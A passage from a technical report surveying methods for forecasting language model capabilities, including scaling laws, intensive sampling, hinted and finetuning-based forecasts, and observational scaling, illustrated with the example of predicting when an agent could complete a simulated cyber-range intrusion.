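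The 39% figure does not mean that forecasts fail 61% of the time, because Lourie and colleagues counted sudden climbs as irregular, even though an S-shaped curve can describe them once there are models on both sides of the climb. Some of the irregularity also came from how researchers ran the tests. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave an erratic curve in one project and a clean one in another that offered a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in a project whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. One version of another test had the wrong answers marked as correct, so the researchers left it out. Forecasters should therefore check for regularity in each task and testing setup, since a good fit on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good fit on the next.

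Xu and colleagues compared several forecasting methods. They trained eight small models, the smallest with 122 million parameters, and used them to predict the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks.

| Method | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss first, then accuracy | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Accuracy directly from compute | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Accuracy from compute, with questions grouped by difficulty | 1.55 | 2.68 |

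The two-step method did worst of the three, with its largest error on GSM8K. Grouping helped because questions in a benchmark start to improve at different scales and level off at different success rates, so one curve cannot fit them all. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from each small model, grouped questions with similar success rates, and discarded the groups whose trends they could not extrapolate. They then converted the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score for the whole benchmark. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, only about 53% of the questions remained.

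That conversion relies on results from existing models, in some cases one as large as Qwen2-72B. A company building the most capable model in the world cannot find such a model, though a company catching up with its competitors can. The method was also less accurate for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The largest error for that model was 8.11 points.

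Krajewski and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for skipping the loss. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, and fitted accuracy Q to compute C with

−log Q = A / C^α

after adjusting for guessing. When they predicted larger models from smaller ones, the average relative error was about 2%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies. On a set of hard science questions, one two-step curve matched the small models better than one of the direct curves did and still predicted the large models less well, so a close fit is no guarantee of a good forecast.

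The conditions were favourable, however. The largest models had at most 6.7 times the compute of those used for the fit, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of 1,000. The researchers also excluded runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance because those results are too noisy, so their formula cannot be fitted to a task on which every run scores zero. Training data also mattered. Models trained on C4 alone still improved predictably at general question answering, but stayed near chance on code and maths.

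The Delphi ladder, released in 2026, shows how much the two steps can differ in reliability. It runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a model description published by the open-model project Marin. The team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than that model needed, and the forecast was within 0.2%. That is an impressive result for the first step, but it applies only to loss, not to any test score.

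For the second step, Marin measured the log-probability of each option on multiple-choice tests and the loss per byte of text on tests with written answers. It then used an S-shaped curve to convert these into scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Marin fitted this curve to models from outside the ladder because its own models score near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, even as their probabilities improve.

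van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, report what happens if a forecaster uses the accuracy of the Delphi models alone. Every model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, and the largest scored 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to accuracy for models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs came out 13 points too low. Adding models up to 10²², only a tenth of the final compute, reduced the error by just one point. (Giving the small models hints brought the forecast within 3 points.) Direct fitting worked well for Krajewski and colleagues because their small models already had some skill at the tasks. Here the small models had almost none, and the forecast missed about half of the final score.

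Other researchers have replaced fixed formulas with learned predictors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) used a general-purpose predictor for tabular data to forecast larger models' average score on ten tests from smaller models' results. The average error was 1.62 points, but the largest models it forecast had only 1 billion parameters. The method also underestimated the strongest models, which is more dangerous in a safety forecast than overestimating them.

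Li and Liu also fixed a prediction of the future loss of a Marin model with about 535 billion parameters on 25 August 2026, when the model was 4% of the way through training. Over the next 14 measurements, up to 15% of training, their average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law. The advantage came from using the run's first measurements. When their method used only data from smaller models, its error was 0.079, worse than Marin's. Early measurements from a run can therefore make a forecast more accurate, but waiting for them leaves less time to build safeguards than forecasting before training starts.

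### From single answers to agents

Every success so far concerns either the loss or questions that a model answers in one go. The formula that links loss to accuracy depends on this. Xu and colleagues derive theirs by assuming that each question has exactly one correct answer, so that the chance of success equals the probability of that answer. Most programming problems, and nearly all cyber-attacks, have many valid solutions. The chance of success is then

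P(success) = Σ p(y)

where the sum runs over every valid solution y. The log-likelihood of a single reference solution covers one term of this sum, which is usually a tiny one. If a solution is 500 tokens long and the model gives each token an average log-probability of −0.4, the probability of that exact text is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The same model might solve the problem most of the time in its own words. Its log-likelihood could also improve because it has learned to imitate the style of the reference solution without getting any better at the problem.

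van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether the log-likelihood of reference solutions could at least rank weak models correctly. They chose seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and seven that answered between 1.7% and 3.0% of a selection from Humanity's Last Exam. They measured agreement with the true ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Log-likelihood scored 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam. On AIME, sampling about two answers to each problem did equally well. The models were very close in ability, so this was a demanding test. But a forecaster who is watching for the first signs of a dangerous ability has to tell apart models that are just as close.

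Long tasks make the conversion even harder. A reference attack might be 10,000 tokens long, with a true loss of 0.5 per token. If the forecast loss is wrong by 0.2%, the precision achieved for Delphi, the error is 0.001 per token. Over the whole attack, this adds up to 10, which changes the probability of that exact sequence by a factor of about 22,000. The error in the forecast success rate could be much smaller, since other sequences also succeed, but no formula connects it to the error in the sequence's probability.

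An agent also has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. When evaluators measure the log-likelihood of a reference attack, they give the model a history in which every earlier action was correct and measure the probability it assigns to the next one. A real agent may have mistyped a password, triggered an alert or spent an hour on a useless lead. Whether it recovers depends on how it behaves in situations that the reference attack doesn't include. A better model may also assign more probability to the correct command at some step but still choose a plausible wrong one whose probability has risen more.

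Training after pretraining also makes success harder to forecast from pretraining loss. Companies turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent by training it further on instructions, human preferences and completed tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such methods can raise scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute, and that scores therefore vary widely among models with similar compute. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to pretrained models and warn that later training may require different formulas. The Delphi models have had no such training either. Two agents built on the same pretrained model have the same pretraining loss, but only one might be able to complete an attack. A larger token budget or a better scaffold can make a similar difference without changing the model.

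To use the two-step method on Halden Freight, the forecaster would need a group of models with comparable losses that succeed at different rates, all tested with the same scaffold and the same budget of 50 million tokens. The forecaster would fit the second curve to those results. If every existing model has failed all 50 attempts, the forecaster can still predict the next model's loss, perhaps to within a fraction of a percent, but has no data for converting that loss into a success rate.

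## Getting a signal when the success rate is near zero

If a model failed all fifty attempts at Halden Freight, an evaluator could not tell how far it was from success. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would probably get that result, and so would one that succeeds once in a million. The difference matters to a forecaster because a success rate that rises a hundredfold with each generation of models is a clear trend, even if every generation scores zero on an ordinary test.

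Researchers can detect a trend in near-zero success rates in two ways. They can take far more samples, until even a weak model occasionally succeeds. Or they can make the task easier by known amounts, measure how the success rate changes, and extrapolate to the original task.

### Sampling until something succeeds

Hu and colleagues call their version of intensive sampling PassUntil. The evaluator samples answers from a model until r of them have passed, notes the total number of samples K, and estimates the success rate as r/K. Easy questions finish after a few samples, so most of the sampling goes into questions where successes are rare. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and gave up on a question after 10,000 samples for HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, and after 100,000 for their other tests.

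Estimates based on one or two successes are rough and tend to be too high. Suppose the true rate is 0.01% and the evaluator stops at the first success. There is a 10% chance that this success comes within about 1,050 samples, which makes the estimate at least about 9.5 times the true rate. If the evaluator instead stops after r successes, and this takes K samples, the estimate r/K averages about nine times the true rate for r = 1 and twice the true rate for r = 2. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias but requires at least two successes.

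To extrapolate to larger models, Hu and colleagues fit

success rate = exp(−c·N^(−a))

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. The formula follows from the scaling law for loss if one correct answer is far more likely than all the others, and if the loss on each of its tokens falls towards zero at the same pace. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

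log(−log(success rate)) = log c − a·log N

Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds 0.01% of the time and one with 0.4 billion succeeds 1% of the time. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 9.21 and 4.61. Quadrupling the size halved this value, so 4^(−a) = 1/2 and a = 0.5. Each further quadrupling halves it again, to 2.30 at 1.6 billion parameters and 1.15 at 6.4 billion, which correspond to success rates of 10% and about 32%. With 50 attempts each, the two smallest models would probably both have scored zero.

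The forecast is fairly insensitive to errors in the first measurement. If the smallest model's true rate were 0.03% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for a model with 6.4 billion parameters would fall from 32% to 23%. If it were 0.003%, the forecast would rise to 41%.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on two series of models, one trained on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. Each series ran from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and they predicted the largest model's success rate from the six smaller ones. They fitted the formula both to the average over all questions and to each question separately.

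| Test | Actual rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code models | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed models | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first forecast in the last column, the paper's headline result, missed by only 0.05% of the true value. The worst forecast in that column was 19% too high, which would still be very useful for a task on which the largest model succeeds about once in 400 attempts. But the extrapolation was short, because the largest model used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as the next largest.

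Fitting each question separately helped on three of the four tests, because questions improve at very different speeds. As models grew from 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, success on one HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On another, it stayed at zero for the three smallest models and then reached 0.8%. Where a question had too few successes to fit, Hu and colleagues estimated its success rate from the loss on the reference answer. Their best forecasts therefore combined sampling with the loss-based method.

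Very small success rates can also come from luck. In the film test, Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions because the titles were common words such as "it", which even tiny models sometimes produced by accident. Larger models did no better on those questions than smaller ones. Luck can also affect scores on AIME, a mathematics competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. The weakest of the seven models that van Adrichem and colleagues ranked on AIME scored below 0.1%, so it's hard to tell whether its score reflects any mathematical ability.

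### Curves that accelerate

The formula assumes that *a* stays the same as models grow, but Hu and colleagues found tasks where it does not. They tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five tasks, *a* increased with model size, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, leaving too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

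Acceleration makes a large difference to a forecast. The success rates of the two small models in the example above give a = 0.5, and we can let the value of a change with each further quadrupling in size.

| How a changes | 1.6 billion parameters | 6.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.4, then 0.3 | 7% | 17% |
| Stays at 0.5 | 10% | 32% |
| Rises to 0.75, then 1.0 | 20% | 67% |

All three curves pass through the same two measurements, so the forecaster cannot tell from the data which one is right. Measuring a third and fourth small model would help only if the acceleration has already begun at their size.

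Hu and colleagues proved that, under their formula, the curve slows down when a task has many steps, although people often suggest that many steps cause sudden jumps. Suppose success on each step follows the formula with its own values of c and a. Improvement on the quickly learned steps drives the early gains, and then the slowest step limits success on the whole task. A forecaster who fitted a constant a to small models would overestimate the success of larger ones.

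Hu and colleagues offer another explanation for acceleration. A model may contain several mechanisms that could each solve the task, and the best one determines the result. If a mechanism starts out worse but improves faster, it eventually overtakes the others, and the curve then bends upwards. A formula with two such mechanisms fit the accelerating tasks better than the original formula. They acknowledge that this is weak support, because they fitted the curves after seeing the results and did not examine the mechanisms inside the models.

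The same algebra would apply to an attack that can succeed by any of several routes. A real intrusion has many steps, which should slow the curve, and often several routes, which should speed it up. So we can't tell from the theory which way a forecast for Halden Freight would err. The forecaster should calculate the forecast under several values of a, as in the table. Acceleration produces the more dangerous error, because the model arrives earlier than expected.

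### Why the hardest tasks dominate repeated sampling

An evaluator can also keep the model fixed and study how much more it achieves with more attempts. This requires no new training, and it bears directly on attackers who can retry. If an evaluator has n samples for a task and s of them succeeded, the standard estimate of the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

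where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in 100 samples, pass@10 is about 27%.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, applied this to mathematics and programming tests with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. They also tested an agent on SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bugs in software projects, and counted a complete run with tools as one attempt. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. For most models and tests, the share solved followed

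−log(average pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

which is a power law in the number of attempts. There were exceptions. The fit was poor on a set of formal proofs, and all eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the competitive programming problems even with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training.

Plotting the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of samples gave similar S-shaped curves for models of one family on one test, with the weaker models' curves shifted to the right. A weaker model given many attempts therefore solved about the same share as a stronger model given few. If the same pattern held for a hazardous task, giving today's model extra attempts would indicate what a later model could do on its first try.

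However, the average curve cannot be applied to a single task. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) notes that for a problem with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. The paper confirms this on individual problems and shows that the average falls more slowly because of a small number of very hard problems.

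Consider a test with equal numbers of problems at four levels of difficulty. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

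The average rises by about 25 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, while each row rises from almost zero to near certainty within two or three columns. By 10,000 attempts, nearly all remaining failures come from the hardest problems. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that an exact power law with exponent b appears if the number of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

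This result led to a forecasting method that needs less sampling. The evaluator fits a distribution to the single-attempt success rates of all the problems, including the number of problems with no successes, and uses it to calculate pass@k for large k. On simulated data with a known answer, the method's estimates of b had about a tenth of the error of an ordinary curve fit. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling for the same accuracy. The method works well for an average over many tasks. Among the tasks with no successes, it can estimate how many have a success rate of, say, one in a million, but it cannot identify which ones.

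Extreme-value statistics can also forecast rare outputs from a single model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that each of a few hundred queries produces an unwanted output, and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). In the upper tail, the score that one query in n exceeds should rise linearly with log n, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. It also applies only to further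 use of the same model, not to the next model.

### Making the task easier by degrees

van Adrichem and colleagues start from the observation that a model which never solves a problem alone may solve it with help, and that the amount of help it needs is informative. They define a hint level H, with H = 0 for the original test, and use three methods of hinting:

- In truncation, the model sees the first part of a worked solution, and H is the fraction shown.
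- In masking, the model sees the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out. H is the fraction left visible.
- In logit mixing, a stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose every token. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, and the method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test.

The solutions leave out the final answer, so that the model can't simply copy it. Accuracy rose smoothly with H for nearly every model, including those that scored close to zero without hints. It also rose with model size at a fixed H. The researchers therefore fitted one S-shaped surface to both:

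accuracy = max(floor, low + (high − low)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constants "low" and "high" are the limits of the S-curve, and the floor is the score that very weak models get. The forecaster fits the surface to small models at every hint level, then uses it to predict the value for a large model at H = 0.

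A hypothetical test shows why this helps. The floor and the lower limit are 0, the upper limit is 1, β₁ is 2, β₂ is 6 and β₃ is −47.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | Half hint | Full hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| 10²² | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 88% | 99% |

A forecaster who has only the first two models sees success rates near zero in the "no hint" column. The other columns show how much a tenfold increase in compute helps and how much each part of the hint helps. In this example, a full hint has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in compute, so the forecast for the model at 10²³ FLOPs without a hint is 27%, the smallest model's success rate with a full hint.

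The forecast depends on that exchange rate staying the same at every hint level and model size. The small models can't be used to check this near H = 0, because they all score close to zero there. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the fitted surface with the measured one for the Delphi ladder, the series of models that Marin trained on a single recipe. The two surfaces agreed reasonably well overall, but they differed most where scores were close to zero, which is also where the forecast depends most on a constant exchange rate.

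### How well hinted forecasts have done

van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on the Delphi ladder and four families of finished models, using grade-school maths (GSM8K), AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. The median error in forecasting a family's largest model was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an S-curve fitted to the unhinted scores of the same small models. In the main comparison, hinting did better in 17 of 19 cases.

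Some of that margin comes from the ordinary curve's poor predictions when it has nothing to fit. For the Qwen2.5 family on AIME, the curve based on the two smallest models predicted that the largest model would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. A sensible forecaster would not have relied on the ordinary curve in that case, so 4.3 points is a better guide to the method's value than the ratio of the two errors.

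Most of these forecasts averaged the results of truncation and masking. On the Delphi ladder, when the target had more than ten times the compute of the models used for the fit, forecasts from masking alone were much too low and those from truncation alone were much too high. The errors partly cancelled, but there is no obvious reason why they should on a new task. Weak models also made poor use of written hints. Below 10²² FLOPs, the Delphi models got at most 12% of the maths problems right under truncation, even when given the entire solution except the answer.

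Logit mixing worked better on Delphi because the teacher influences every token, however weak the model is. The researchers made nine forecasts using models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute. The average error was 3.3 points, and the largest was 6.6. These results required three training runs with different random seeds at every size below the largest. With one run per size, the average error rose to 10.2 points, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that identical recipes can produce models with very different abilities. The need for several runs is a practical obstacle because many published model families have only one at each size.

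Logit mixing can also reverse the order of the models. On AIME, the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate hint levels. A weaker model's logits differ less between tokens, so the teacher's logits more easily determine the combined choice, which in effect gives the weaker model a bigger hint. At H = 1, when the model and the teacher had different top tokens, the combined choice followed the teacher 51% of the time for the smallest model and 37% for one 14 times larger. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely fixed this, but the researchers devised the correction after seeing the problem and tried it only on AIME.

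A hint that makes a test easier is useful only if it gives different results for two models that both score zero without it, and does so because one is closer to solving the problem. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a "hint" that supplies the correct answer with probability H. Accuracy then equals H + (1 − H) times the unhinted accuracy, so every model that scores zero without the hint scores H with it, and the extra data don't help tell these models apart.

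Extra attempts meet that condition, so they can also serve as a hint. Van Adrichem and colleagues set H to the base-2 logarithm of k, fitted the same surface to pass@k, and used the fit to forecast success on one attempt. This generally beat the ordinary curve but did worse than using partial solutions as hints.

They also used hints to rank models of nearly equal ability. One hinted attempt per problem ranked the models as accurately as about five ordinary attempts on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam. Log-likelihood had ranked the same models slightly worse than chance on Humanity's Last Exam, where the correct order depended on the number of attempts. Agreement between the ranking by single attempts and the ranking by pass@k fell from 0.62 at k = 5 to 0.05 at k = 50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about which of two weak models is closer to a dangerous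 ability if one assumes an attacker who can try many times and the other assumes an attacker who can try only once.

### Forecasts from finetuning

Hints help a model while it works on a problem. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave the help beforehand, by training models briefly on examples of the task. They found that such finetuning makes the climb from chance begin in weaker models, and that more examples move the starting point further. They described that point as a level of pretraining loss, E, and fitted

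E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are constants. To forecast when ordinary models will begin to improve, they reduce D to the handful of examples that a normal prompt contains.

They fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (which tests whether sentences are grammatical), the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which scores actually began to rise. They then removed the more advanced copies to see how early the forecast would have worked. It worked with 4.3 times less compute for MMLU and 3.9 times less for GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less for CoLA and 1.9 times less for CommonsenseQA. These margins are small for anyone who needs time to build safeguards, because the compute used for successive generations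 of models can differ by more than that.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. Meta's Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. After finetuning all three sizes on different amounts of data, the researchers predicted that success would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The predicted loss at that size was only 0.15 below that of the largest Llama 2 model, which had 70 billion parameters. On this curve, an error of 0.1 in the loss would change the required model size by a factor of two or three.

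The method predicts when improvement begins, but a forecaster who needs to know when success will pass 20% would still have to estimate how fast success rises after that. Snell and colleagues warn that finetuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applies the same idea to SWE-bench, the collection of software bugs from which the Lite version comes. Finetuning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters raised their success rates from about 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted law explained 95% and 99% of the variation. This close fit to small finetuned models is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a larger model would be. The starting rate of about 5% is also well above the rates at which a forecaster has no signal.

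### Starting an agent partway through a successful run

The natural way to truncate an agent's task is to replay the first part of a successful run and let the weaker model continue from there. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggested this but did not try it. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, October 2026) did something close to it for a commercial purpose. Developers want to know which base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, will make the best programming agent after expensive further training. They can't find out by running the base models as agents. Five of the six tested in the paper solved none of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection from SWE-bench. The sixth solved 20.2%, but three of the others overtook it after further training.

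Yu and colleagues collected successful runs by much stronger agents and found the first step in each after which the repaired program passed its tests. They gave the base model the full history of the run up to just before that step and let it continue. A task counted as solved if at least one of K continuations passed the tests. They ranked ten base models this way and compared the ranking with that of their fully trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order) was between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on K and the source of the runs. HumanEval scores had a correlation of −0.39 with the same final ranking.

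More samples did not always help. With runs from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation fell from 0.99 at K = 16 to 0.91 at K = 32, because the strongest models succeeded too often for the test to distinguish them. A hint that is too generous hides differences between models, as does a task that is too hard.

Log-likelihood did well in this setting. Yu and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to the successful agent's decisive action, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.96 with the final one. Averaging over every step of the run instead gave a correlation of 0.92. This is compatible with log-likelihood's failure on Humanity's Last Exam, because the models there were nearly equal in ability, while the ten programming agents ranged from 39% to 81% after training.

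The study has only ten models, and Yu and colleagues give no margins of error. More importantly for a safety forecast, it predicts how models rank but not their success rates. A forecaster couldn't tell from it whether a model that succeeds 30% of the time from the decisive step would succeed 3% of the time from the beginning, or never. The earlier steps may contain most of the difficulty, and an agent that takes over a flawless run hasn't had to recover from its own mistakes. Estimating the success rate on a whole task from several prepared starting points requires further assumptions about how the parts combine.

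Faults in the test setup can produce a success rate near zero. During the tests, some requests returned nothing when the servers were overloaded, and the software recorded those attempts as ordinary failures. One model scored zero under those conditions and 34.7% when the researchers reran it properly.

### What the methods need and what they cost

Intensive sampling needs a reliable way to recognise a success among thousands of failures. A program's tests or a proof checker can do this automatically. Brown and colleagues found that without such a check, extra samples soon stop helping the user. On a mathematics test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples per problem, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But the accuracy of the best automatic method for choosing a final answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Success is easy to recognise in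 the Halden Freight case, because the testers can see whether the customer database has reached the outside server.

Hints require someone who has solved the task or knows how to. This is usually possible on a cyber range, even when no model can complete the task, because the people who built the network know a route through it and can carry out the attack themselves. It would not be possible for a hazard that no expert has ever worked through from start to finish.

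A model that succeeds 0.01% of the time needs 10,000 attempts on average for a single success. At the $10 per attempt that AISI paid on its cyber tasks, that comes to $100,000 for one model on one task. Van Adrichem and colleagues roughly estimate that one attempt on a cyber range costs $3,000 to $5,000, which would bring the total to $30 million to $50 million. Their estimate is probably too high because it multiplies a limit of 100 million tokens by one flat price. Most of an agent's tokens are earlier work that it rereads, and companies generally charge much less for those. Hu and colleagues took 100,000 samples for questions about dates, but even at a lower price, nobody is likely to do that for a 20-hour attack.

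A moderate increase in sampling is more realistic. Fifty failures in a row rule out success rates above about 6% with 95% confidence, and 1,000 rule out rates above about 0.3%. On the example curve with a = 0.5, a model with a 0.3% success rate is about a quarter of the size of one with a 6% rate, so running 1,000 attempts instead of 50 would let the evaluator notice the rise at about a quarter of the model size. At $10 per attempt, 1,000 attempts cost $10,000, which is cheap for that much warning, but at $3,000 per attempt they cost $3 million.

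Hinted attempts give more information for the same money, and on long tasks they are also shorter, because the agent starts partway through. But the evidence for them is limited. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested their forecasts only on questions that a model answers in one go, and Yu and colleagues ranked agents only on software repairs. An evaluator could begin to fill this gap with The Last Ones, an AISI range that some models have now completed. The evaluator would run older models from several points along a known route, fit the surface to their results, and check whether the surface predicts how often newer models complete the range from the beginning.

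## Forecasting agents from general capability scores

An outside evaluator often can't measure a closed model's loss, and may not be able to afford thousands of attempts at a long task. Scores on standard tests are much easier to find, because developers and independent testers publish them for nearly every model. If models that do well on tests of knowledge, maths and programming also do well as agents, an evaluator could use those scores to estimate how a model would do on Halden Freight before running it.

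### From public benchmarks to a new task

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) turned this idea into a method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They call the method observational because it uses models that other people have already trained. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, for 77 pretrained models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes built with similar recipes.

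Training compute alone is a poor way to compare families. Llama-2-7B scored 43.8% on MMLU after 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs of training. Phi-1.5, a small model trained on text that other models had written, scored 43.9% after about a seventieth of that. Ruan and colleagues therefore put a measure of general ability between compute and the task:

1. They reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers by principal component analysis. This finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. The first is roughly an overall average, the second emphasises maths and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.
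2. Within each family, they fit a straight line S = θ·log C + ν, where S is a component and C is training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some recipes make better use of compute. For the first component, the line explained more than 90% of the variation.
3. They map the components to the new task with score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ is the S-shaped function used for the hinted forecasts. The constants are the same for every family, so all the models can contribute to one fit.

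An evaluator can use the S-curve alone to predict how an existing model will do on a new test. To forecast a model that does not exist yet, the evaluator also needs the line that predicts capability scores from compute, which holds only within a model family.

Ruan and colleagues first tried the method on tasks from the catalogue of emergent abilities. For tasks such as unscrambling words, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and tested it on 30 others, some trained with up to 75 times as much. The components predicted the rise in performance far better than compute did. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the forecasts held up well. Forecasts were less accurate for transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks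 tests that skill.

### How far the agent tests reached

Ruan and colleagues tested forecasts of agent performance on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. They held out the top 10% of models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard). The forecasts were close to the actual scores, even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points above those used for the fit. It is unknown how far the forecasts extrapolated in training compute, because the companies had not disclosed how much they used.

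Two strong models are a small sample for testing a method. When the researchers instead held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low. The method also used the held-out models' known scores on ordinary benchmarks, so it did not have to predict how good the next model would be.

Written in terms of the original benchmarks, with each score between 0 and 1, the AgentBench forecast is 0.01 + 0.99·σ(X), where

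X = 2.34·MMLU + 0.82·ARC-C + 0.32·HellaSwag + 0.54·Winogrande + 0.60·TruthfulQA − 0.42·GSM8K + 2.63·HumanEval − 6.37

Programming has the largest weight in the forecast. For a model with a forecast score of 10%, raising its HumanEval score from 30% to 70% increases the forecast to about 23%. The same gain on HellaSwag, which tests predicting how a described scene continues, increases it only to 11%. A large weight on programming makes sense for agents that work by writing commands, but the benchmark scores are correlated, so the fit cannot show which skill causes the improvement.

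### Six routes from compute or date to a score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of forecasting the performance of models that did not exist yet. They predicted benchmark scores from training compute or release date, either directly or through one of two measures of general ability. These measures were the first principal component and the chess-style Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

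The indirect routes use two equations. For release date and Elo, they are

Elo = c·date + d

score = σ(e·Elo + f)

The researchers fitted the S-curve to all models and the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that set a record when they came out.

They backtested the six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each route to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

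| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

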